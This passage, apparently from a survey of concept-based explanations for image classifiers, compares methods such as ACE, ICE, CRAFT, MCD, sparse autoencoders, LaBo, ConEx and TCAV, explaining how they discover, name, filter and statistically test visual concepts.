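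On photos of metal nuts with coloured marks, the best ACE setting found about ten usable concepts on average, and half of them matched the defect. Two of the SPACE settings found just one, which matched. SPACE produced fewer concepts that didn't match the defect, but not necessarily wider coverage. The researchers judged the matches themselves, which was fairly easy for marks and cracks but would be harder for subtler concepts.

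Posada-Moreno and colleagues computed the scores in these experiments at the last layer before the final probabilities, where a single TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. An average score therefore shows how consistently the refitted CAVs pointed towards the class, not how many photos responded. In the example runs on concrete, the highest average that ACE gave any crack concept was 0.61. SPACE also has limits, because a patch must be large enough to contain the feature, and the tiling creates seams that could mislead a classifier trained to find edges or breaks.

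### Splitting activations into parts

Zhang and colleagues' method, Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), uses the activations of whole photos instead of segments. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a late layer has a list of activations for each position in a coarse grid over the photo. ICE finds a few patterns whose weighted sums approximate the lists at all positions in all the photos of a class.

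The technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Put the activations in a matrix V, with one row per position and one column per activation. The algorithm searches for two smaller matrices, S and P, that make the error U as small as possible:

V = SP + U, with no negative numbers in S or P

Each row of P is a pattern that serves as a concept's direction, and S gives the amount of each pattern at each position. Suppose a layer has three activations per position, and the algorithm finds the patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). After looking at example photos, an analyst names the first pattern "stripes" and the second "grass".

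| Position | Activations | Amount of stripes | Amount of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's flank | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Ground | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Legs in the grass | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The third row is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3), so the error for this row is zero. K-means would have to assign this position to stripes, to grass or to a cluster of its own, but the factorisation can record both stripes and grass. Principal component analysis (PCA), a more common way to simplify data, also mixes patterns but allows negative amounts, so it might describe a position as some animal minus some grass, which is hard to picture.

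Multiplying S by P rebuilds the activations. ICE passes these through the rest of the network and measures how much information was lost by how far the predictions change. It normally uses the last layer before average pooling, where the gradient is the same for every photo. A constant gradient ruins the TCAV score, but it gives each concept in ICE a fixed weight. If the zebra logit weights the three activations by (1, 0.5, −0.5), then stripes have a weight of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and grass has a weight of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Before averaging over positions, the third position contributes 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4, the same as with the original activations.

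Zhang and colleagues compared the three ways of finding patterns. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, factorisation came close, and clustering was worst. They then showed 157 people a photo with one concept highlighted, along with example images of five concepts from the same class, and asked which concept matched. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, people were right 74% of the time with factorisation, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. Factorisation clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but beat clustering by a statistically significant margin in only one. Its main advantage over clustering is therefore that it loses less information. The clustering in this study also worked on activations instead of segments, so it was only a stand-in for ACE.

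### Crops and sub-concepts

CRAFT, the method that produced "dirt" and "ski pants" for the misclassified astronaut, combines factorisation with pieces of photos. Fel and colleagues use rectangular crops, which they enlarge to the network's input size. Modern image classifiers are often trained on enlarged crops, so these should be closer to the network's training images than segments on a grey background are, although enlarging them still changes their scale. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions and factorises the resulting matrix as ICE does.

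CRAFT also selects photos differently, using those that the network assigns to a class instead of those that people labelled with it. The astronaut photo would therefore count as a "shovel". If CRAFT used only correctly classified photos, it could miss the concepts responsible for errors.

Fel and colleagues also address the choice of layer. Activations for photos of one class become more alike towards the end of a network, because the network has to separate that class from all the others. Concepts that were distinct in earlier layers can then merge into one group that makes no sense to a viewer. When this happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations from an earlier layer. The new patterns are sub-concepts of the first, and an analyst can repeat the process for any that remain unclear.

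To test this, Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with a concept or with one of its sub-concepts. Machine learning experts and non-experts both chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. In an odd-one-out test, non-experts were right 61% of the time with concepts and 67% with sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Using an earlier layer seems to make concepts somewhat clearer, though people still missed at least a quarter of the odd ones out.

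CRAFT ranks its concepts by how much of the variation in the network's output is due to each one, alone or in combination with others. To measure this, it multiplies the amount of each concept by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the output changes. Removing concepts in this order changed the output faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

The user study in which CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's outputs also included ACE. Fel and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. For a husky-versus-wolf classifier with a hidden bias, CRAFT scored 1.53, Grad-CAM heatmaps 1.34 and ACE 1.15. For fossil leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and ACE 1.05. Neither helped with two similar species of fox, for which CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78.

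### Concepts with more than one direction

ICE and CRAFT represent each concept as a single direction. A wheel seen from the side and one seen at an angle may produce quite different activations, in which case these methods must either list two concepts or represent both views poorly with one direction. In multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues allow a concept to be a subspace, which contains all combinations of several directions, as a plane contains all combinations of two.

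To find these subspaces, MCD tries to rebuild each activation vector from as few of the others as possible. Vectors that help to rebuild one another probably lie in the same subspace, so they go into the same cluster. PCA then finds the main directions within each cluster. MCD puts whatever the concepts don't cover into a remainder. If φ is a photo's activations after average pooling, w the weights for a class, and b a constant, then

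logit = φ₁ · w + φ₂ · w + … + φ_rest · w + b

where φ₁ is the part of the activations that lies in the first concept's subspace, and so on. The contributions add up to the logit exactly, and the last product shows how much the named concepts leave out. For one photo of a police van, the largest contributions came from concepts that seemed to represent windows and the van's painted markings.

Vielhaben and colleagues deleted concepts from photos in order of importance, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels deleted, so that methods with larger concepts had no advantage. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with ACE or k-means. With PCA, the first concept usually covered the whole object, so the explanation was little more informative than a heatmap. They labelled the PCA version "ICE", but Zhang and colleagues had recommended factorisation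 instead, so the comparison did not test ICE in its recommended form.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested whether people understood MCD's concepts, which MCD's developers had not done, and found that they understood them poorly. Their paper, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), proposes a modified version, HU-MCD, which gets its segments from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines of objects and parts. To avoid grey padding, HU-MCD passes a mask through the classifier along with the image. At each layer after the first, the mask removes activations that depend only on the hidden area, so the network behaves almost as if the image had the irregular shape of the segment. The remaining steps follow MCD.

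Forty-one people matched highlighted regions to concepts, in a task similar to the one in the ICE study.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

People could recognise half of MCD's concepts but had trouble telling them apart, because the concepts for one class looked very similar. ACE scored 43%, compared with 99% in its original odd-one-out test, but the tasks differ. Here people had to match a new photo to one of several concepts from the same class, which is closer to how someone would use an explanation.

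HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD when Grobrügge and colleagues deleted concepts from photos or restored them, although its lead over MCD was sometimes small. For "tailed frog", it found human hands, probably because people were holding the frogs in many photos. Its segments come from a model trained on outlines that people drew, so they follow what people see as a unit. The classifier may divide up the image differently, which is also the objection to SLIC.

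### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods usually work on one class at a time and return perhaps 10 or 25 concepts. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead uses sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of concepts from a whole dataset and were first widely used on language models. For example, the 2025 paper *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* applies them to vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and compute a vector of activations for each patch.

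A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild these vectors. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, write the two steps as

z = σ(Wᵀx + b₁) and x̂ = Dz + b₂

Here x is the vector of activations and z is a much longer list of numbers, one for each concept. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, for example by keeping only the 12 largest. The columns of D are the concepts' directions, and the second step multiplies each active concept's direction by its number in z and adds up the results. Training adjusts W, D and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few concepts can be active at once, each has to account for a large part of x, and researchers hope that this leads it to represent one recognisable thing.

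The approach resembles ICE's factorisation, in which patterns also add up to the activations. But ICE might use 10 patterns for one class, and all of them can be present at one position. Benou and Riklin Raviv used 8,192 concepts for patches, with about 12 active in each patch, and another 2,048 for whole images. Their concepts come from all of ImageNet and aren't tied to particular classes, so a concept such as "wheel" can apply to cars, bicycles and carousels.

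*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests how well the concepts found by sparse autoencoders and older methods match labelled objects and parts in ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. Sparse autoencoders did better than k-means, PCA and a variant of non-negative factorisation on almost all measures. This is good evidence that they find things people recognise, but the comparison doesn't test whether a classifier uses those things to predict a class.

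Benou and Riklin Raviv also link patch concepts to image concepts, so that "street" might consist of pedestrians, cars and a crosswalk. They checked the links against Part-ImageNet, where annotators have outlined the parts of objects, such as a bird's wings and tail. The learned links recovered 89% of the true object-part pairs, compared with 63% for a method that counted which concepts occur together. However, Benou and Riklin Raviv needed the annotators' outlines to find the concept for "wing" among 8,192 candidates.

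They then trained a linear classifier on the image concepts and suppressed individual patch concepts to see how its predictions changed. Suppressing "snake body" where the snake was visible lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, one of the three largest effects among the parts. Suppressing random concepts had almost no effect. The new classifier was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than one trained on the original activations (78.4% against 80.2%). It is a concept bottleneck model, and its explanations apply to itself, not to another classifier that an analyst wants to understand.

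### Giving a discovered concept a name

With any of these methods, a discovered cluster or direction has no label until someone, usually a researcher, looks at the examples and gives it one. Ghorbani and colleagues call their own labels subjective interpretations, and Fel and colleagues say only that CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

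Zhang and colleagues measured how much people agree on names for concepts by asking them for one or two words per concept and comparing the meanings. They offered no list of labels because people who are unsure would pick the nearest option, which would make a concept look clearer than it is. On ImageNet, agreement didn't differ significantly between factorisation, clustering and PCA, even though people matched factorisation's concepts to photos far more accurately than PCA's.

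A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 concepts, too many to name by hand. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the most common solution is to collect the inputs that activate a concept and ask a language model what they have in common. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) gives each concept's highest-scoring images to a model that accepts images. Because the model receives only the strongest examples, its label may not fit images in which the concept is weakly active.

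Another approach uses CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and texts in one vector space, so that a photo of a dog lies near the word "dog". CLIP-Dissect compares a concept's activations across many images with how well each word in a list fits those images, and labels the concept with the word that matches best. Because it matches words to whole images, a concept that responds to licence plates may get the label "car".

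Benou and Riklin Raviv correct for this by comparing words with individual patches. Their study with 32 participants used 15 concepts that the two methods had labelled differently, and people preferred the patch-based labels. Participants could also answer "none of the above", whereas the automatic method always assigns the best-matching word in its list, even if none is right.

The names "jersey", "player" and "torso" could all describe the same cluster of basketball segments, but each suggests a different fault in the training photos and a different way for an analyst to correct it. To distinguish them, the analyst could collect photos of jerseys on hangers and of players in other clothes, then score each set with TCAV.

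## Taking candidate concepts from labelled datasets, word lists and language models

An analyst can start with named concepts, such as "jersey" or "striped", and look for each one in the classifier. The names can come from a labelled dataset, a word list or a language model. Unlike unsupervised discovery, this approach doesn't require a person to name the patterns it finds, but the candidates come from outside the classifier, which may not use any of them.

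### Labelled datasets and word lists

Broden, the labelled collection that often supplies example images for TCAV, combines several earlier datasets and covers about 1,190 concepts, including textures, colours, materials, objects and parts of objects. Its labels also mark where each concept appears in an image, so researchers can use Broden to check explanations as well as to build them. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) used it to check a method that highlights the region of a photo corresponding to a concept. On a ResNet-50, the method's hit rate was 0.44 for objects, 0.19 for parts and 0.11 for colours.

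Broden's labels cover everyday scenes, so they don't include specialised concepts such as microaneurysms or pinholes in cast metal. Specialised datasets, such as CUB, a set of bird photos labelled with 312 attributes, each cover one subject and take a lot of work to label.

Word lists take less work to use than labelled datasets. ConceptNet, a database that links everyday words to related ones, can return concepts for a class name without any images. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that ConceptNet works well only for fairly common single words. For the class "great white shark", they had to look up "great", "white" and "shark" separately. ConceptNet had no entries for bird species such as the groove-billed ani, and a bird classifier built on its concepts was right 2% of the time, compared with 74% for one built on a language model's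 suggestions. On four datasets with more ordinary class names, the difference was at most about 1.5 percentage points. Other researchers start from a general vocabulary of about 13,000 words and prune it automatically.

### Prompting a language model

Oikarinen and colleagues got candidate concepts from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. They wanted to turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model without paying people to label concepts. For each class, they asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They put two worked examples before each question and asked it twice because the answers vary. For "scuba diver", the features included "flippers" and "a diving tank". The question about surroundings is useful for finding faults because a classifier may rely on the background.

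Five filters then shorten the combined list. Two of them compare phrases by converting each phrase to a vector and computing the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

1. Length. Delete phrases of more than 30 characters.

2. Similarity to class names. Delete phrases whose similarity to any class name is above 0.85, because "it is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing.

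3. Duplicates. Delete a phrase if its similarity to another phrase already in the set is above 0.9.

4. Presence in the data. Score every training image against the phrase with CLIP, average the five highest scores, and delete the phrase if the average is below a cutoff. The cutoff ranges from 0.25 to 0.28, depending on the dataset.

5. Learnability. For each remaining phrase, look for a direction in the network's activations whose values rise and fall across the images as CLIP's scores do. Delete the phrase if the similarity between the two patterns is below 0.45 on validation images.

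GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts in total for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos. Oikarinen and colleagues list every phrase that the filters removed. For the class "automobile", the table shows the removed phrases that concern cars, although GPT-3 may have proposed some of them for trucks.

| Filter | Deleted phrases about cars | Concepts left in all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | 174 |
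| Similarity to class names | "a car", "car", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Duplicates | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station", "a street", "a strong engine" | 154 |
| Presence in the data | "a mechanic", "passengers", "several seats inside", "windows all around" | 147 |
| Learnability | "a wheel" | 142 |

The duplicate filter removed only one concept from each pair, so "four wheels", "a gas station", "a road" and "an engine" stayed in the set. In the finished model, "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" had the largest weights for "automobile". Without the filters, the three largest weights were for "cars", "car" and "a car", and "bed" had a small positive weight.

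The presence filter can delete concepts that do appear in the images. On CIFAR-10, which includes cars, deer and horses, it deleted "windows all around", "legs" and "long legs". It measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase, and CLIP responds weakly to such small photos. The filter can therefore remove a concept because CLIP, rather than the classifier being explained, failed to recognise it.

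The filters had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 86.3% with all of them and 86.6% with none, but Oikarinen and colleagues intended them to make the model easier to read and less computationally demanding to train. The similar accuracies mean that one cannot tell from accuracy whether a concept set is sensible. When the researchers generated the ImageNet concepts a second time, accuracy stayed almost the same (71.9%), but the explanations of individual photos used partly different concepts with different weights.

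Some details that distinguish similar classes are missing from the list. The ImageNet model confused a barn spider with a European garden spider, and Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this kind of mistake to missing concepts, since fine patterns can be hard to put into words. They recommend using automatically generated lists together with a human expert.

None of the five filters checks what the original network used for its predictions. A bottleneck model doesn't need this check because it is built to predict from the concepts. For an analyst who wants to explain an existing classifier, the 142 phrases are still only candidates, because the classifier may not use the concepts they describe.

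Researchers still use the procedure with language models newer than GPT-3. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) applies several of the filters to suggestions from GPT-4. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the filters reduce the average number of concepts per class from 26 to 17 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises the length limit to 50 characters and replaces CLIP with a version trained on medical images.

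### Choosing concepts that separate classes and cover the candidates

The filters mostly test phrases one at a time. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) instead scores a whole set of concepts for each class. Its method, LaBo, also builds a bottleneck model. LaBo prompts GPT-3 for 500 sentences per class, using prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like", then splits them into shorter phrases and deletes the class name. It chooses up to 50 of these phrases per class by balancing two measures.

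Discriminability is high when a phrase fits the images of only a few classes. LaBo uses CLIP to compute the average similarity between the phrase c and the training images of each class, then divides by the total over all classes. This gives each class y a share p(y|c), and the score is

D(c) = sum over all classes of p(y|c) · log p(y|c)

Suppose the classes are zebra, horse and lion. If "black-and-white stripes" has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its score is about −0.64. If "four legs" has a share of one third for each class, its score is about −1.10. The stripes score higher because their share is concentrated in one class, but the score does not depend on which class that is. If GPT-3 wrongly generated "a thick mane around the face" for zebras, the phrase could still score well because most of its share would go to lions.

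Coverage keeps the set from repeating itself. For every candidate phrase, LaBo finds the most similar phrase already chosen and adds up these similarities. If the set already contains "black-and-white stripes", adding "striped coat" raises the total very little, while adding "short upright mane" raises it more. LaBo builds the set greedily, adding whichever phrase most improves the weighted sum of discriminability and coverage.

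Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing phrases on 11 datasets. The figures are average accuracies.

| Selection method | One training image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the class | 54.6% | 84.9% |
| Random | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| Coverage only | 59.7% | 85.6% |
| Discriminability only | 61.0% | 85.3% |
| Both | 63.0% | 85.7% |

Choosing the phrases that best matched the class worked worse than choosing phrases at random, presumably because the best matches tend to repeat one another or fit other classes too. With plenty of training images, the choice of phrases made little difference to accuracy.

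For a sample of classes, annotators judged whether LaBo's five most heavily weighted phrases described photos of the class. On average across the datasets, a phrase fitted only 24% of the photos, although the low resolution of some datasets partly explains this. The annotators also checked the ten images that CLIP matched most strongly to each phrase, and agreed with 14% of the matches, compared with 22.5% when LaBo chose phrases at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that its selection method favours more specific phrases, which CLIP finds harder to recognise. On ImageNet, LaBo's phrases still did better on both measures than phrases taken from Wikipedia or from WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

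Some of the most heavily weighted phrases could not describe a photo. One phrase for the arctic tern was about breeding in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia. One for the Barberton daisy stated the flower's scientific name but gave the dandelion's instead. CLIP still scores every image against such phrases, and the scores can help separate classes. A bottleneck model can therefore rely on a phrase that doesn't explain its predictions, because nobody can say what visible property the score measures.

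### Class-specific sets in ConEx

A more recent method, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, uses a language model's suggestions to explain classifiers that already exist.

ConEx first asks GPT-4o for candidate concepts, using the prompts from label-free bottleneck models. The candidates included "long sharp beak" and "s-shaped neck" for the green heron, and "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for the golden retriever. A text-prompted segmentation model then outlines whatever matches each candidate in the photos of that class. ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the photos and its outlines meet a 20% threshold for overlap with the object. For CUB's 200 bird species, this left 348 concepts, or fewer than two per species on average unless species share them.

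Elisha and colleagues tested other thresholds by building heatmaps from the concepts. They revealed or deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how the classifier's confidence changed. Stricter thresholds of 40% for both criteria made the heatmaps worse, probably because they removed useful concepts. Looser thresholds also made them worse by admitting noisy concepts.

The overlap criterion favours concepts on the object over those in the background, a drawback that this test may not reveal. If a classifier recognises police vans partly by the asphalt, an analyst needs asphalt in the concept set to find that out. An explanation that leaves out a spurious correlation is incomplete if the classifier relies on it, although Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts which make sense to people may reduce the influence of such correlations on explanations.

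ConEx represents a concept as the average activation of 100 segments that show it minus the average activation of 100 segments that show other concepts. It then tests only the concepts that passed the earlier selection, by blanking out the matching region and running the classifier again. If the probability of "green heron" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the concept gets a weight of (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25.

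In one study, 58 people gave concept sets for ten ImageNet classes average scores of 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts corresponded to the class. The sets made sense to participants, but the study didn't compare these ratings with ratings for another method, and they don't measure whether the classifier uses the concepts. A list of floppy ears and golden fur would correspond well to "golden retriever" even if the classifier relied only on tennis balls. In a separate task, people matched highlighted regions to concepts correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. Elisha and colleagues warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

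*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also uses a separate list for each class, with 25 concepts per list. It uses CLIP to map how strongly each concept matches different parts of an image.

### Turning a phrase into a direction

Computing a TCAV score requires a direction in the classifier's activation space, which analysts usually find by collecting example images. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) avoids this step by using CLIP, which, unlike an ordinary image classifier, processes text as well as images. CLIP's vectors and the classifier's vectors for the same images are related in a simple way.

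First, the method inserts the phrase into many templates, such as "a photo of {}", converts each caption into a vector with CLIP's text encoder, and averages the vectors. This reduces the influence of any one caption's wording. For a setting such as "in a tree", the method can also average over captions that name different objects in a tree.

Next, the method passes ImageNet training images through both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder. This gives two vectors for each image, f(x) from the classifier and e(x) from CLIP. It then finds the matrix W and the constants b that make the squared error

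‖Wᵀf(x) + b − e(x)‖²

as small as possible on average. This is ordinary linear regression. The fitted map places any image's activations in CLIP's space, where the method can compare them with the phrase. The analyst needs to fit the map only once per classifier and can then try any number of phrases.

The same map also yields a direction for the phrase in the classifier's own space. Suppose the classifier has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the map gives 2a₁ + a₂ as the first CLIP coordinate and a₁ − a₂ as the second. If CLIP represents "striped" as (0.6, 0.8), an image's match with "striped", ignoring the vectors' lengths, is

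0.6(2a₁ + a₂) + 0.8(a₁ − a₂) = 2a₁ − 0.2a₂

The match rises fastest along (2, −0.2), so this direction can serve as the CAV. Moayeri and colleagues also tried fitting a map from CLIP's space to the classifier's and moving the text vector into the classifier's space instead. This worked less well, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the spaces of most classifiers they studied.

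CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains. A photo of stripes is closer to the word "striped" than to the word "dotted", but both words lie some distance from all photos. All text vectors share this offset, so the directions for "striped" and "dotted" would share a large component unrelated to stripes or dots. A common correction is to subtract the average text vector from every text vector and the average image vector from every image vector, which leaves only the differences between phrases and between images.

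The results are good for such a simple map. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked ImageNet classes by how well they matched "red food", American lobster was among the highest, and photos of uncooked lobsters ranked lowest within that class. On a dataset with labelled attributes, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.8 without using any of the attribute labels. This means it would rank a random image with an attribute above a random image without it 80% of the time.

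Later methods modify the map. CE-FAM instead trains a small nonlinear network on activations from every layer, because Kuroki and Yamasaki were concerned that late layers lose simple features such as colour. Language-guided CAV (LG-CAV), from 2024, adds further modules to improve the quality of text-derived CAVs, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026).

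A phrase that matches an image may be unrelated to the classifier's prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give the example of a photo that a classifier labelled "cat". Matching phrases to the whole photo's activations produced "cushions", because cushions took up much of the picture. Their method, TEXTER, finds the six units that contributed most to the prediction, generates an image that activates them strongly, and matches phrases to that image. For the cat photo, this produced "whisker spots".

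For vision transformers, TEXTER needs a sparse autoencoder to find suitable units. A transformer assigned the generated images to the expected class 99% of the time with a sparse autoencoder, but only 11% of the time without one. TEXTER reflects what the classifier computes more closely than matching descriptions to the whole photo does, but it is still limited to a list of 130 descriptions per photo. Of these, 100 come from a language model given only the predicted class, and 30 come from a vision-language model also given the photo.

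### Generating the example images

An analyst can also turn a phrase into a CAV by using an image generator to make the examples. The analyst generates, for example, 200 pictures of "striped" and fits the direction as usual, without CLIP or a map between models.

Astolfi and colleagues tested whether generated images can replace real ones. They used 3,860 real images covering 41 concepts, such as "cracked", "leather", "steeple" and "guitarist". Three generators (Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1) each produced 200 images per concept from fixed prompts. The researchers then compared the CAVs computed from real images with those computed from generated images in four classifiers.

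The average cosine similarity between real and synthetic CAVs was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion, so the directions are related but far from interchangeable. Similarity also varied widely between concepts: it was between 0.73 and 0.84 for "steeple", but between 0.16 and 0.31 for "cast iron".

The generated images were also too similar to one another. Astolfi and colleagues used CLIP to compare images of the same concept and found an average similarity of 0.74 for real images and 0.86 to 0.91 for generated ones. As a result, a CAV from generated images stabilizes with fewer examples. An analyst who checks only the CAV's stability could mistake this for quality, even though the images leave out much of the concept's real variety.

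To see whether this affects explanations, the researchers scored each concept for a related class, such as "striped" for "zebra", using Visual-TCAV, a variant that measures how much a concept contributes. Scores based on real and synthetic images differed by about 0.04 on average. This was more than the average drop of 0.031 in the real-image scores when the researchers used an image editor to remove the concept from the class photos. The synthetic-image scores fell by 0.013 to 0.016, about half as much, so they were less responsive to whether the concept was there.

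The editing seems to have worked reasonably well, since larger drops in the real-image scores tended to go with larger drops in the classifier's confidence (rank correlation 0.66). The study used only one prompt template for textures and one for objects. More varied prompts, or a few real photos to guide the generator, might narrow the gap.

### Agents that propose concepts and test them

Concepts taken from labelled datasets, language models and image generators reflect what people or a language model expect a class to look like, but a classifier may rely on something else. Better pictures or a better map would not solve this more basic problem. A language model asked what is commonly seen around a shovel might well suggest dirt, but probably not the ski pants that helped a ResNet-50 mistake an astronaut for a shovel. It also would not suggest that a factory's classifier recognises defective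 parts by the letters on a mould.

One response is to test each guess on the classifier and use the results to make the next one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that works this way. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since far surpassed. SAIA can query the classifier, look up the highest-scoring images, generate new images and edit existing ones. Unlike TCAV, it needs only the classifier's scores.

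In one case, SAIA investigated what made a model recognise teddy bears. It first concluded that the model gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. A separate step then generated images of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere and compared their scores. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. It repeats this cycle up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

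To measure SAIA's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies of 18 types. Each model combined an object detector with an attribute check that lowered the score if the attribute was missing. For example, a model might detect birds but respond more strongly to birds on a beach. A language model then compared SAIA's descriptions of the stronger dependencies with those of three simpler methods. It rated SAIA's closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference.

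SAIA did better when a model required two attributes at once, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach. It found both in 80% of these cases, while an agent without the self-checking step never did. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding one. Each percentage is based on five models.

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to widely used models and found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody knows the full list of features these models use, but the models' scores rose and fell with the attributes in newly generated images. A developer could check the crosswalk result by testing YOLOv8 on photographs of pedestrians away from crosswalks.

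SAIA can still test only the hypotheses that its language model generates. Li and colleagues tested it on some models with dependencies that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. SAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of these models less well than that of models with more familiar biases, though the descriptions improved over successive rounds. The researchers suggest that the language model's biases narrow the range of hypotheses and make it too likely to confirm them. SAIA is also limited by the quality of the generated images, especially for rare objects that the image generator draws badly.

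## Filtering candidates down to the concepts specific to a class

Discovery methods and language models can propose dozens of concepts for a class, many of which the classifier may not use. An analyst can narrow the list in four steps.

1. Score. Fit each candidate's CAV many times, with a different batch of random photos each time, and compute the class's TCAV score from each CAV.

2. Test. Check whether the scores differ from what chance would produce, and discard candidates that fail.

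3. Rank. Order the remaining candidates by their average score or by the size of their effect.

4. Compare. Score the same candidates for other classes, and drop those that matter just as much there.

TCAV covers the first three steps. The fourth, which makes the result specific to a class, is left to the analyst.

### Testing one candidate against chance

An analyst can fit a CAV to any set of photos, even one with no shared concept. The linear classifier will find a boundary between 50 random photos and 50 others, and the resulting direction may get a high TCAV score. Kim and colleagues guard against this by refitting the CAV, typically 500 times, and checking that the scores are consistent, as they should be for a meaningful concept.

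They then apply a two-sided t-test. The null hypothesis is that the average score is 0.5, as it would be for a concept that raises the logit as often as it lowers it. The test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

With 500 runs, a t above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance 5% of the time. Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction with m = 2, which lowers a 5% threshold to 2.5%. Because the test is two-sided, a concept with an average score of 0.1 can also pass, but it counts against the class and so doesn't belong in a list of concepts that lead the classifier to predict "zebra".

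Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) consulted TCAV's developers and report in *Best of both worlds* that the published code compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) defines significance in the same way. This comparison is safer because the scores of random CAVs need not average 0.5 for every class and layer. If they average 0.6, a candidate that also averages 0.6 could pass the test against 0.5 but would fail the test against random CAVs.

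The number of runs also varies in practice. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool for exploring the concepts that ACE finds, trains 20 CAVs per concept by default. The usage example in Kim and colleagues' code release sets the number of random experiments to 2, enough to show how the software works but far too few for a reliable test.

A concept's score can also be inconsistent from layer to layer, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives examples from ImageNet classes such as "dock" and "lionfish". An analyst who tests several layers and reports the best one needs to correct for all of the tests.

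### Testing many candidates

Suppose an analyst tests 200 candidates, none of which has any effect. At a 5% threshold, about 10 will pass by chance, and halving the threshold still lets through about 5. A Bonferroni correction for all 200 tests requires a p-value below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false pass to 5% at most. However, it will also reject some concepts with a real but modest effect.

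Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, compare the problem to screening thousands of genes for a link to a disease. Geneticists often accept a few false findings but limit the share of findings that are false, known as the false discovery rate. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) uses the same standard to select concepts. At a rate of 10%, about two of 20 selected concepts will be false on average.

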